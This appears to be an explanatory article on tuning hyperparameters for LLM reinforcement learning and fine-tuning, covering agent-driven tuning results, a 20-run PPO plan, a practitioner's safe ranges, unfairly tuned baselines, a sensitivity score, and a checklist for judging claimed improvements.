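In *LLMZero*, AI agents read the training curves, choose a checkpoint to resume from and often change three or more settings at once. When the KL loss rose 16-fold in a chemistry run without improving validation scores, the agents raised β fivefold. Their settings scored higher than those found by grid search, random search and a general coding agent on all four automatically scored tasks. On science questions, the scores were 58.5 for LLMZero, 56.6 for the coding agent, 55.8 for random search and 53.0 for grid search.

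With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the consistent lead across tasks is stronger evidence than any single gap. The grid covered only the learning rate and the LoRA rank, while the agents could change many more settings, so part of the lead over grid search may come from the larger search space. The agents' model calls cost $48 in total, compared with $3,545 for the coding agent.

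Other results from 2026 are mixed. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) found that agents could beat human engineering on narrow tasks with clear scores, but did not match expert teams at general post-training. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents chose the data, learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank for five rounds of supervised fine-tuning. In seven of nine pairings of agent and model, an earlier round scored higher than the last on the agent's feedback tests, so an agent's final model should be compared with its earlier ones.

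### A plan for 20 full runs

This plan for PPO with a learned reward takes the clip range, batch size and number of updates per round from a published pipeline. It sets the length limit and temperature by sampling from the starting model, and rescales the reward scores to a standard deviation of 1 before the first run.

| Step | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|
| Published settings, full length | 1 |
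| Four other learning rates, a quarter of full length each | 1 |
| Two learning rates with three values of β, full length | 6 |
| Best two combinations, three new seeds each | 6 |
| Published settings, two more seeds | 2 |
| Reserve | 4 |

The search starts with the learning rate because a bad one can ruin every later comparison. Short trials favour high rates, so the third step tests both the best stable rate and the next lower one. It varies β at the same time because the learning rate and β both affect how far the policy moves. A separate judge ranks the six runs.

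The repeats show whether the winner beats the published settings, though with three seeds per setting, only large differences can be detected reliably. If the two finalists are equally good, picking the one with the higher average score overstates its performance by about a third of the standard deviation between runs. People then compare the chosen model with the published-settings model on prompts not used in the search.

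The reserve is for failed runs. Whatever remains can be used to test one change based on the logs, such as a higher upper clip bound if the current one clips many tokens. The plan leaves out weight decay, Adam's other constants and finer steps in the learning rate, because their effects are probably too small to detect with this budget.

When the reward in GRPO comes from an exact check, β can start at zero. The six full-length runs can then test three batch sizes, each at the learning rate given by the square-root rule and at half that rate.

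### One practitioner's rules

*What Broke & Why* includes a table of safe ranges. These reflect one author's experience with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs, and some of the ranges conflict with other evidence.

| Setting | Verma's safe value | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 14B model | 5e-7 to 1e-6 | some smaller models did best at 1.4e-6 to 1e-5 |
| GRPO clip range | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | the same as DAPO |
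| GSPO clip range | about 0.0003 | Khatri and colleagues got better results with values about ten times larger |
| β | at least 0.001 | several pipelines with exact checks use 0 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.85 and 1.0 beat 0.6 in one comparison |

Verma also advises changing one setting per run and recording the change, so that the likely cause of a failure is clear. The book's main example shows how hard this advice is to follow. A 14-billion-parameter coding model lost nearly all its entropy in 30 steps, which Verma blames on the symmetric clip range. But the run also used a learning rate of 1e-5, ten times the upper limit of the safe range. The next run added both a new clipping method and a KL penalty, and entropy did not collapse. Verma acknowledges that this run combined fixes and was not a controlled test.

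Changing one setting at a time works better for diagnosis than for optimization, where interacting settings have to change together. Increasing the batch size and rescaling the learning rate to match can count as one change.

Verma recommends ruling out faults in the data, reward, evaluation, software integration, hardware and configuration before tuning any hyperparameters. Two quick checks are whether the starting model solves almost none or almost all of the problems, and whether training reward rises while the task score falls.

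### When one method gets more tuning

A new method can appear better because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Rate Matters* by comparing plain LoRA with nine variants in supervised fine-tuning. On mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best learning rates for plain LoRA and one variant differed by a factor of ten. When each method used its own best rate, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Lee and colleagues also examined 64 earlier studies and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

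Comparisons between PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) had a similar problem. DPO had often done better on academic benchmarks, but *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that well-tuned PPO beat it.

Even a sweep can leave a baseline poorly tuned. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared their own method with PPO on 12 reasoning tasks, using an exact check. They tested 16 combinations of learning rate and β for PPO on one task, then used the best combination on all 12. Their method averaged 68% and PPO averaged 35%.

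The best learning rate tested, 1e-4, was the lowest in the grid, so a lower one might have worked better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a range of tested values can miss the best one. On three tasks, PPO ended with exactly the starting model's score, so it may have learned almost nothing on them.

A comparison that uses identical settings can also be unfair. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), agents invented variants of GRPO and trained all of them with the same hyperparameters, under instructions not to tune. A good variant could lose because those settings didn't suit it.

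Tuning can also include evaluation settings. Xu and colleagues allowed the sampling temperature used in testing to vary in their population but kept it fixed in the independent runs. Some of the population's advantage may therefore come from better sampling at test time.

Choosing settings on the test set also exaggerates results. Adnan and colleagues report that they chose the data, group size, β and stopping point by test score. Their best model cut the penalty by 27.9%, while a default configuration with no test-informed choices cut it by 8.3%. The best model also had more training data, which accounts for some of the gap, but without separate validation data we can't tell how much is selection bias.

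Monteiro Paes and colleagues set a better example in their learned-reward experiments by listing the settings and largest gain for every GRPO and PPO run in their sweeps and marking the runs that appear in their main results.

### A score for dependence on tuning

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* measures how much a method gains from separate tuning on each task:

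$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) - \max_h \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

E is the number of tasks, and Γ(e, h) is the score on task e with settings h, rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task. The first term uses the best settings for each task, and the second uses one set chosen for all tasks.

Suppose a method gets these scores:

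| Settings | Mathematics | Dialogue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Tuning each task separately gives an average of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single choice for both tasks is B, which averages 0.70, so Φ = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. A rival method with a tuned average of 0.80 and a Φ of 0.02 would average 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 with its best single choice. The rival would be worse for someone who can tune every task, but better for someone who needs one set of settings.

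In the paper's simulated-robot experiments, which used built-in rewards, the normalization methods that improved PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive. The study took over 4.3 million runs. With few runs, noise inflates Φ because the first term uses the highest score on each task, which is partly luck. If 20 settings are equally good and each gets one run on each of four tasks, Φ averages about 0.9 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise instead of zero.

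### Checklist for a claimed improvement

- **Trial budget.** Did each method get the same number of trials, of the same length, on the same tasks? Count the trial runs from before the main experiment too.
- **Ranges.** Does the paper list every value tested for each method, including the baseline?
- **Best value.** Does it lie inside the range? If it is at the edge, the method may not be fully tuned.
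- **Seeds.** Did the winning settings get new runs after selection, and is the gap larger than the noise?
- **Selection data.** Did the choice of settings and checkpoint use different problems from the final test? With a learned reward, did people or a separate judge make the final comparison?
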